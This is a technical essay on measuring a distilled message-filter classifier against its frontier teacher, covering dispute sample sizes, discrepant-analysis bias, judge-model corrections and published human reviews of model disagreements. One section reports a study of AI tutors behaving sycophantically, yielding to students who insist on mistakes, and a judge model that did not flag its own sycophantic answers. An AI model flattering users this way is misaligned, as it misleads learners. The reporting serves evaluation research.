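The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a true split of 60 to 40, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 disputes. The table also shows how many messages both models would have to label to produce that many disputes, if they disagree on 8% of messages.

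| True split of the disputes | Gap in accuracy | Disputes needed | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 0.8 points | about 780 | about 9,750 |
| 60 to 40 | 1.6 points | 194 | about 2,430 |
| 65 to 35 | 2.4 points | 85 | about 1,060 |
| 70 to 30 | 3.2 points | 47 | about 590 |

The formula is an approximation, and the exact test is slightly stricter. With 194 disputes, the exact test detects a 60–40 split about 76% of the time, so about 210 disputes would be safer.

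With 80 disputes, the student has to win at least 50 for the result to be significant. A student that truly wins 60% of disputes would reach 50 only about 37% of the time. If the engineers' vote came out at 46 to 34, they would have too few disputes to tell whether the student was better or the models were equally good. With more than two labels, they should leave out the disputes that neither model won and apply the test to the rest.

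### Why disputes alone make both models look too accurate

Correcting the test labels only where the raters overruled the teacher overstates both models' accuracies if the models are sometimes wrong together. Suppose the student and teacher agree on 900 messages and disagree on 100, and the raters side with the student in 60 of the disputes. If every agreement counts as correct, the student is right on 960 messages and the teacher on 940. If both models were in fact wrong on 60 of the 900, the student is right on only 900 messages and the teacher on 880.

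| | Agreements assumed correct | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 96% | 90% |
| Teacher | 94% | 88% |
| Gap | 2 points | 2 points |

The gap is right, but both accuracies are 6 points too high, which is exactly the share of messages that both models got wrong.

Medical researchers argued about this practice in the 1990s, when new DNA tests for chlamydia were replacing culture, the older laboratory method. Culture missed some infections, so comparing a new test with it counted some correct results as false alarms. To correct for this, many researchers used a third test to recheck only the samples on which the first two disagreed, a method called discrepant analysis. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, pointed out that the resulting estimates are too high even when the third test is perfect. In a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu made the more basic objection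 that a new test shouldn't help determine the truth it is measured against. In discrepant analysis it does, because its results decide which patients get the third test.

The effect can be much larger for a rare category than for overall accuracy. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. A new test and an older one agree on 211 patients, and a perfect third test sides with the new test on eight of the other nine. The corrected table puts the new test's accuracy at 99.5%, while its true accuracy is 96.4%. The table puts its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) at 97.8%, but the new test detected only 44 of the 51 sick patients, or 86.3%. Both tests missed six of the same sick patients, and the corrected table counts all six as healthy. *Quantifying the bias associated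 with use of discrepant analysis* likewise reports that the bias in sensitivity is particularly affected by the proportion of abnormal specimens when that proportion is low. A filter for rare harmful messages has the same problem, because the harmful messages that both models miss are counted as safe, along with thousands that really are.

Correcting the disputed labels can only raise the student's score, no matter who corrects them. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. If the engineers settled their 80 disputes by flipping a coin, the student's score would rise from 92% to about 96%.

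Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that uncorrected comparisons are biased too, and that the corrected figures may be closer to the truth. For the student's overall accuracy on a yes-or-no task, they are closer only if the number of errors the models share is less than half the number of disputes the student wins. With 5 shared errors in 900 agreements and 90 wins in 100 disputes, the correction moves the student's score from 90% to 99%, and its true accuracy is 98.5%. In Wang's study, the correction would have moved the student's score further from its estimated accuracy of 88.8%. The student's agreement with the teacher was 91.3%, and counting all the agreements as correct would have given 96.7%.

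The practice continues in medicine. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 disputed results and reported that agreement on positive results then rose to 95.3%. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its disputed results but kept the original performance figures, which is safer if nobody has checked the results on which the tests agreed.

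### Checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the agreements and weight each group by its real size:

accuracy = sum over all groups of (group's share of all messages × share correct in the group's sample)

Suppose raters check 150 of the 900 agreements in the example and find that both models were wrong on 10. The estimated share of agreements that are correct is 140/150, or 93.3%, so the student's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.933 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 90% and the teacher's is 0.9 × 0.933 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 88%.

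*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) works out the method and its margins of error for diagnostic tests. It divides cases into four groups by the two tests' results, as in Wang's table. In its invented example, 3,000 patients take a new test and an imperfect older one, and 200 patients from each group then take a perfect test.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Sick, out of the 200 checked |
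|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 |

When the sample results are scaled up to the real group sizes, the new test detected an estimated 1,950 of about 2,040 sick patients, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Using the older test alone as the standard would have given 90%, and using the perfect test only where the two tests disagreed would have given 98.6%. The four samples required 800 perfect tests. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that testing patients at random, without first dividing them into groups, would have required about 1,450 for the same precision.

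Skipping the weights is also a mistake. Of the 192 cases that Wang's scheduler reviewed, the student was right on 154 and the teacher on 135, giving unweighted accuracies of 80% and 70%. Disputes make up 40% of the reviewed cases but less than 9% of the full set, so the unweighted figures make both models look worse and increase the gap between them from 2 points to 10. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for inferring facts about speakers from text, deliberately includes a large share of the items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels, and cautions that Claude's scores need to be read with that selection in mind.

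A small sample of agreements leaves a wide margin of error. Wang's estimate of about 70 shared errors comes from nine cases, so the accuracies of 88.8% and 86.6% could easily be 5 points too high or too low. The gap of 2.2 points would stay the same, though, because both accuracies include the same estimate of shared errors. Developers can therefore label almost only disputes if they just want to choose between two models, but they should label mostly agreements if they want to publish an accuracy figure.

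### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A judge model can label far more messages than people can, so developers may want to combine its labels with a few human ones. The judge's labels alone aren't reliable even for ranking classifiers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if yes-or-no classifiers are each right wherever the judge is right, ranking them by agreement with the judge puts them in exactly the wrong order. If the judge is right on 90% of messages, such a classifier with 95% accuracy agrees with it on 95%, while a perfect classifier agrees on only 90%.

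Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts that error. The judge scores the student on a large random sample. People score it on a small random sample, which the judge scores too:

estimated accuracy = judge's score on the large sample + (human score − judge's score on the small sample)

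Suppose the judge marks 66% of the student's verdicts right on 10,000 messages. On another 200 messages, people mark 142 of the verdicts right (71%) and the judge marks 134 right (67%). The judge's figure was 4 points too low on the small sample, so we add 4 points to 66% and estimate that 70% of the student's verdicts are right. The method works even if the judge is biased, but the 200 messages must be a random sample of the same traffic. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to ranked results and tries it in a live product test.

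Another correction uses two error rates instead of the average error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates how often the judge marks a correct verdict right, q₁, and how often it marks a wrong verdict wrong, q₀. If the judge marks a share p of all verdicts right, then

estimated accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge marked 128 of the student's 142 correct verdicts as right and 52 of its 58 wrong verdicts as wrong, this formula gives 69.7%, almost the same as the first method.

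The judge's help makes the estimate more precise only if its scores track the human scores closely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of the prediction-powered estimate, which has one part for each sample:

variance = variance of the judge's scores / size of the large sample + variance of (judge's score − human score) / size of the small sample

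The first part is tiny because the large sample has 10,000 messages. The second depends on how often the judge and the people differ, and they differed on 20 of the 200 messages. The 95% margin of error is 4.4 points, compared with 6.3 points for the 200 human labels alone. To get the same precision without the judge, the developers would need about 400 human labels.

The same judge is much less useful for a better student. Suppose people mark 184 of 200 verdicts right (92%) and the judge again differs from them on 20, marking 16 correct verdicts wrong and 4 wrong verdicts right. The human labels alone have a margin of 3.8 points, because the correctness of a student that is nearly always right varies less from message to message. With the judge, the margin is still about 4.4 points, so the developers would get a more precise estimate without it.

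A weighted version of the method avoids this loss by weighting the judge's scores according to how well they match the human labels. In this case it reduces the margin to about 3.2 points, so 200 human labels give the same precision as about 270 would on their own.

### Why a judge can at most halve the human labels

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that any such correction can save. The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores:

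largest possible multiplication of the human labels = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ² is 0.5, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even if it labels an unlimited number of messages. They proved that no method can beat this limit if it uses only the scores and gives the right answer on average. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can never save more than half of the human labels.

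The reason is that the student's mistakes are rare and the judge makes at least as many of its own. Suppose the student is wrong on 50 of 1,000 messages, and so is the judge. At best, the judge marks all 50 of the student's mistakes as wrong. Its own 50 errors must then be correct verdicts that it also marks as wrong. Only half of the 100 verdicts it marks as wrong are real mistakes, so a person still has to find out which. If both models have the same error rate e, the squared correlation in this best case is

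ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e))

For e = 5%, ρ² is 0.47, so 200 human labels with the judge's verdicts could give as precise an estimate as 380 human labels alone. As e approaches zero, ρ² approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. A judge with more errors than the student would mark even more correct verdicts as wrong. Dorner and colleagues covered the remaining cases, such as judges that miss some of the student's mistakes, by finding the maximum of ρ² over all error rates.

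Shared mistakes reduce the limit much further. If the student is right wherever the judge is right, the judge makes every mistake the student makes and so never catches one. The limit is then 1.125, so 200 human labels could be as informative as 225 at most. When the teacher is the judge, a student that is more accurate than its teacher but still makes some of the teacher's errors is close to this case.

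High agreement between the judge and people doesn't guarantee that the developers will need fewer human labels. Suppose a student is right on 90% of messages and a judge marks a random 90% of the student's verdicts as right. The judge's scores match the human scores on 82% of messages, and its average score equals the student's true accuracy. But its scores contain no information about which verdicts are wrong, so ρ is zero and the developers need as many human labels as before.

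In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also point out ways around this limit. Dividing the messages into groups before sampling can help somewhat, and a judge can be more accurate than the model it evaluates if the task is easier to check than to do. A message filter is unlikely to offer that second advantage, because checking a verdict means deciding again whether the message is harmful.

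The engineers could use the same correction on disputes alone, with a third model as arbiter on thousands of them and people on a random few hundred. The factor of two doesn't apply if the arbiter is right more often than the student wins, but the limit set by ρ² still does. If the student truly wins 60% of disputes and the arbiter is equally accurate on both sides, the largest possible savings are:

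| Arbiter's accuracy on disputes | Human labels saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 90% | 63% |

The correction also works for an arbiter that favors one side. The earlier arbiter that repeated half of the teacher's mistakes ruled for such a student in only 30% of the disputes. A random sample of human votes would reveal the 30-point error, and using the arbiter's verdicts would still reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 29%.

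## What human reviews of disagreements have found

The engineers would learn most from a blind vote by three or more people on disputes between a student and the frontier model that taught it. Published votes of this kind seem to be very rare. Wang's home-care study comes closest, but its teacher was a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and only one scheduler voted, siding with the student 48 times and the teacher 29 times. Other reviews used more raters or stronger models, but most of their disputes were between two frontier models or between a model and human labels, so they are only indirect evidence of how a student would do.

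### Votes by several people

*Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) used two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge 1,000 summaries by a student model. Claude found invented content in 25.5% of them and GPT-5.2 found none. In a blind evaluation, five annotators reviewed 100 summaries on which the judges agreed and 100 on which they disagreed. The annotators confirmed both judges in 93% of the agreements and sided with Claude in 84% of the disagreements, which is far too many to be chance.

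A vote by experts can also be inconclusive. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) compared GPT-4's labels for habits of thought, such as assuming the worst, with existing human labels for the same texts. Three experts reviewed 101 randomly chosen texts on which the labels differed. Each expert sided with GPT-4 about as often as with the human labels, but one rejected both labels for 45% of the texts, and the others for 5% and 9%. Agreement between the three pairs of experts, measured by kappa, was 0.44, 0.16 and 0.11. The study concludes that the review could neither prove nor disprove that either set of labels was valid.

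Classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels nevertheless performed better than those trained on human labels, probably because GPT-4 applied the categories more consistently. Consistent labels are easier to learn, whether or not an expert would accept them.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples in fact-checking datasets. Five of its authors reviewed an example only if at least one model had disagreed with the human label and three model graders had all approved of that model's reasoning. This is an efficient way to find wrong labels, but it can't show how often models are right when they disagree with human labels in general, because the filter removes cases where the model reasoned badly. The reviewers also read the model's reasoning before deciding, and their agreement with one another was only 52.4%.

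Researchers did reviews like this before language models were used as judges. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used trained classifiers to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets and had crowd workers vote on them. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors.

### A cheap judge against GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides the clearest comparison between a cheap classifier and a frontier model, although JEV is a commercial decision model that was not trained to imitate GPT-6. It compares JEV with GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement, on 990 items from three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the judge picks which of two answers to a hard question is correct. On RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot answers, and on HaluEval, it decides whether the evidence supports an answer.

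One team member reviewed all 163 items where either judge had disagreed with the benchmarks' labels, plus 20 others as controls, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. A language model then checked the reviews, and an author decided how to resolve the items it flagged.

On JudgeBench, the review judged GPT-6 right in 57 of the 69 disputes and JEV right in one, and left 11 undecided. JEV was right in nine according to the benchmark's own labels. GPT-6 was judged right in all 43 of the decided disputes about reasoning, coding and mathematics, so the one dispute decided for JEV was about a knowledge question.

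On RewardBench, both judges scored 92.5% on the full set of 1,500 pairs. In the 400 pairs chosen for review, however, they disagreed on 29. Reviewers judged GPT-6 right in 17 of these and JEV right in 5, with 7 undecided, which gives GPT-6 a 3-point lead in accuracy on the reviewed pairs.

On HaluEval, the review reversed the ranking of the two judges. By the benchmark's labels, JEV made 30 mistakes on the 240 answers and GPT-6 made 32, with JEV right on 6 of the 10 answers where they disagreed. The review found that GPT-6 was right on 8 of those 10. It also found that the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label on 24 of the 26 answers where both judges had contradicted it. After these corrections, JEV had 10 mistakes and GPT-6 had 4. With only 10 disagreements, the 8-to-2 split could be luck (exact binomial test, p = 0.11).

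JEV trailed GPT-6 most on questions that a judge has to work out. By the benchmarks' labels, it was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and whether evidence supports an answer, but it was 7 points behind on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. JEV doesn't write out any reasoning, so it can't be expected to trace a program's behavior the way a reasoning model does.

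### GPT-4o against trained assessors

When a frontier model disagrees with a human label, the person may have made the mistake. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied such disagreements in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, using data from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology. Participants had entered 45 systems that answer questions and cite passages for each sentence. GPT-4o and assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology each judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all.

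On 22 topics, the assessors labeled sentences from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 sentences. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and the labels matched on 72% of 4,165 sentences. Some of the increase probably came from assessors changing GPT-4o's label only when it was plainly wrong, but some may have come from the 14 topics being easier.

Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 random disputes from each topic, 537 in all, and had one independent assessor label them from scratch.

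| How the first assessor worked | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the first assessor | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| By editing GPT-4o's labels | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Random guessing among three labels would match each side about a third of the time, so the first assessors did no better than chance on these disputes, judged by the independent assessor's labels. This was true even when they had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it.

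The result depends heavily on the standards of one person, the independent assessor. On the disputed sentences, the first assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half of the time, and the independent assessor chose "full support" half of the time. A lenient assessor tends to agree with the more lenient of two labels, which was usually GPT-4o's. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, but it also chose "partial support" about half of the time, so the two models may just share a tendency to choose that label.

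Both the assessors and GPT-4o also made plain mistakes. Some assessors overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it marked sentences as partially supported when they only shared a theme with the passage.

People who see a model's verdict may also find it reasonable without thinking it is the best one. In the MT-Bench experiments of 2023, participants chose the better of two chatbot answers. When their choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgement. Participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%, so the 75% is a poor measure of how often GPT-4 was right.

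*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* (2026) gave the models a more direct role in a review of hallucination labels. Two authors first reviewed the cases separately, then discussed them while looking at the original label and both models' predictions. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority of five: the original label, the two models' and the two people's. When both models gave the same label, only one of the two people had to agree with it to make a majority.

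### Eighty-four disputed jailbreaks

Careful human labels do much better. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well frontier models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. An automatic evaluator based on GPT-5.4-mini decided whether each attempt had worked. To check the evaluator, five red-team members (people who attack models to find weaknesses) labelled 600 responses.

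The evaluator and the human labels differed on 84 responses. In 74 of these, only the person had marked the response as a successful jailbreak, and in the other 10, only the evaluator had. Reviewers relabelled all 84, seeing only the request and the response. They kept the original human label in 66 cases and changed it in 18 (21%).

These 18 changes lowered the evaluator's measured miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and raised its agreement with the human labels from 86% to 89%. The evaluator's 100% miss rate for one tested model, GPT-5.5, was due entirely to wrong human labels. The first labels counted five jailbreaks of that model as successful, and the evaluator missed all five, but the reviewers rejected all five labels.

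The team didn't recheck the 516 agreements, which probably contain some wrong labels too. Two people labelled a fifth of the sample separately. Their kappa was 0.80, which corresponds to differing on roughly 10% of responses. If their mistakes were unrelated, each person would be wrong on about 5%, or 30 of the 600. The recheck found 18 wrong labels, so perhaps a dozen more remain among the agreements.

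Human labels did worse in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), where GPT-4o disagreed with human annotators on 31 examples from a dataset of arguments about the minimum wage. A review found that only the annotators were wrong on 13, only GPT-4o was wrong on 17, and both were wrong on one. For another OpenAI model, o3-mini, the annotators were wrong on 10 of 35 disagreements. Counting GPT-4o's answers on those 13 examples as correct would raise its accuracy to 91%, but according to the study that conclusion is premature, because nobody had checked the examples on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed.

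### Reviews that also checked agreements

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a mistake, for example by saying that it comes from the teacher's notes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors, and the same two models judged all 4,529 usable responses, disagreeing on 530. The authors discussed these 530 and agreed to label 520 as sycophantic and 10 as acceptable. Claude had flagged 634 responses as sycophantic overall and GPT-5.2 only 120, so most of the authors' labels matched Claude's verdicts.

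GPT-5.2 had not flagged any of its own responses, although 322 of them were sycophantic according to the final labels. It also passed 200 of the 210 reviewed cases in which Claude had been sycophantic. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore attribute most of the effect to a more lenient standard, rather than to self-preference.

They also reviewed 100 random cases on which the judges agreed. Of the 98 usable cases, they changed 10 from acceptable to sycophantic. About 3,900 responses had passed both judges. If the same share of those were sycophantic, the agreements would contain about 400 missed cases, compared with 520 in the disputes, and the overall rate would be about 23%, well above the reported 14%. Because this estimate is based on only 10 cases, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 29%.

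Since the authors designed the test and decided the disputes together, their idea of sycophancy may have shaped the result. Adding outside reviewers can help check for this. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers questions about Indian financial regulation, two independent people repeated the author's adjudication. A majority vote of all three gave exactly the same split as the author alone, 51.6% to 48.4%. But totals can match even when individual verdicts differ, and the two outsiders agreed with each other on only 62.5% of the questions about time.

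Human reviewers don't always favor the stricter model. In *Peerify*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called claims in peer reviews supported less often than GPT-5-mini did. One person judged their disagreements, seeing both labels in random order without the models' names, and agreed with GPT-5-mini about 49% of the time and with Claude about 41%.

The largest review covered images of white blood cells. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort the cells into 13 types. It disagreed with the dataset's labels on 1,789 images. Haematologists from a Norwegian hospital trust reviewed all of them and could call a case ambiguous if both answers were defensible.

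| | Disputes | Label wrong | Classifier wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1,457 | 803 | 484 | 170 |
| Validation images | 332 | 172 | 140 | 20 |
| Total | 1,789 | 975 (54.5%) | 624 (34.9%) | 190 (10.6%) |

The classifier would still be ahead overall even if every ambiguous case counted against it. But its lead comes mostly from images it had trained on, and a training label is unusually doubtful if a classifier still rejects it after learning from it. On the validation images, the split of 172 to 140 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

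Which side was right also depended on the kind of disagreement. When the label was an ordinary lymphocyte and the classifier chose a variant lymphocyte or a blast (an immature cell), the label was usually wrong. In the opposite case, the classifier was often wrong. A developer could therefore use the kind of disagreement, and not just the overall win rate, to decide which of the classifier's corrections to accept.

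In Gitau and colleagues' study, the haematologists also checked 1,954 training images on which the classifier and the label agreed. They found 8.0% of these labels wrong and another 6.4% ambiguous. There were roughly 31,500 such agreements, so an error rate of just 2.6% would give them more wrong labels than the 803 in the training disputes. The sample was balanced across cell types, so the 8.0% may be too high for the whole set, but most of the wrong labels are probably among the agreements.

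### The results side by side

| Dispute | Reviewers | Blinding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care student v GPT-5.4-nano, 77 cases | One scheduler | Source of each decision hidden | Student 48, teacher 29 |
| JEV v GPT-6 on JudgeBench, 69 | One team member, with an author for flagged items | Labels and verdicts hidden from the team member | GPT-6 57, JEV 1, undecided 11 |
| JEV v GPT-6 on RewardBench, 29 | Same | Same | GPT-6 17, JEV 5, undecided 7 |
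| JEV v GPT-6 on HaluEval, 10 | Same | Same | GPT-6 8, JEV 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 v GPT-5.2 on summaries, 100 | Five annotators | Blind | Claude 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 v GPT-5.2 on tutoring, 530 | The authors, by consensus | None described | 520 sycophantic, mostly backing Claude |
| GPT-5-mini v Claude Sonnet 4.6 on peer reviews | One annotator | Names hidden, labels visible | GPT-5-mini about 49%, Claude about 41% |
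| GPT-4o v first assessor on citations, 537 | One assessor | Worked from scratch | GPT-4o 51–52%, assessor 31–37% |
| GPT-5.4-mini v human labels on jailbreaks, 84 | Members of the team | Labels and verdicts hidden | Human labels 66, evaluator 18 |
| GPT-4 v human labels on cognitive distortions, 101 | Three experts | Both labels visible | About even |
| Classifier v dataset labels on blood cells, 1,789 | Hospital haematologists | None described | Classifier 975, labels 624, ambiguous 190 |

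The table leaves out the 40 disputed proofs that Grayzel had a model regrade, because it covers only human reviews. In most of the reviews that allowed a finding of no winner, between a tenth and a quarter of the disputes ended that way.

### What goes with a win for either side

These reviews are few and differ in many ways, so any pattern in them is tentative. None shows a student beating a frontier model. The home-care student beat a small model, and the blood-cell classifier beat human labels.

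Each of those winners had been trained for one narrow task on more than ten thousand examples. JEV, which takes instructions for any task, lost to GPT-6 on all three benchmarks, by far the most heavily on questions that require reasoning. Filtering messages is a narrow task, and people can usually judge a message by reading it, so the engineers' student has a better chance than JEV had on JudgeBench. But JEV also lost 17 to 5 on ordinary chatbot answers, which required little reasoning to judge.

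The home-care teacher was also noisy, repeating its own verdict only 72.7% of the time, and a student can average out such errors. GPT-6, by contrast, was the most stable judge in its study when the two answers swapped places. Wang's student may have won because its task was narrow or because its teacher was noisy or weak, and a single study can't separate these explanations.

Other teachers may leave as much room for improvement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labelled 100 comparisons, and a majority agreed on 95. The teacher matched that majority on only 62. The people agreed well (kappa 0.71), so confusion among them probably explains little of the gap. A student could do better than this teacher if most of the teacher's mistakes are scattered.

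Expert reviewers don't consistently favor one side. The scheduler and the haematologists sided more often with the small model, and the three experts on cognitive distortions couldn't agree. How carefully the disputed labels were made seems to matter more. The red team practised on shared examples and refined its instructions before labelling, and reviewers upheld 79% of its disputed labels. Reviewers upheld only about a third of those from the TREC assessors, some of whom had missed parts of the passages.

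Blind reviewers haven't consistently favored one side. They sided with GPT-6 against JEV, with people against GPT-5.4-mini, and with the student in the home-care study. Reviewers who can see a model's verdict probably lean toward it, but the evidence from disputes is indirect. At TREC, the rate rose from 56% to 72%, but the two figures came from different topics, and MT-Bench had no comparison group. A more direct test would give two groups of raters the same disputes and show the verdicts to only one group.
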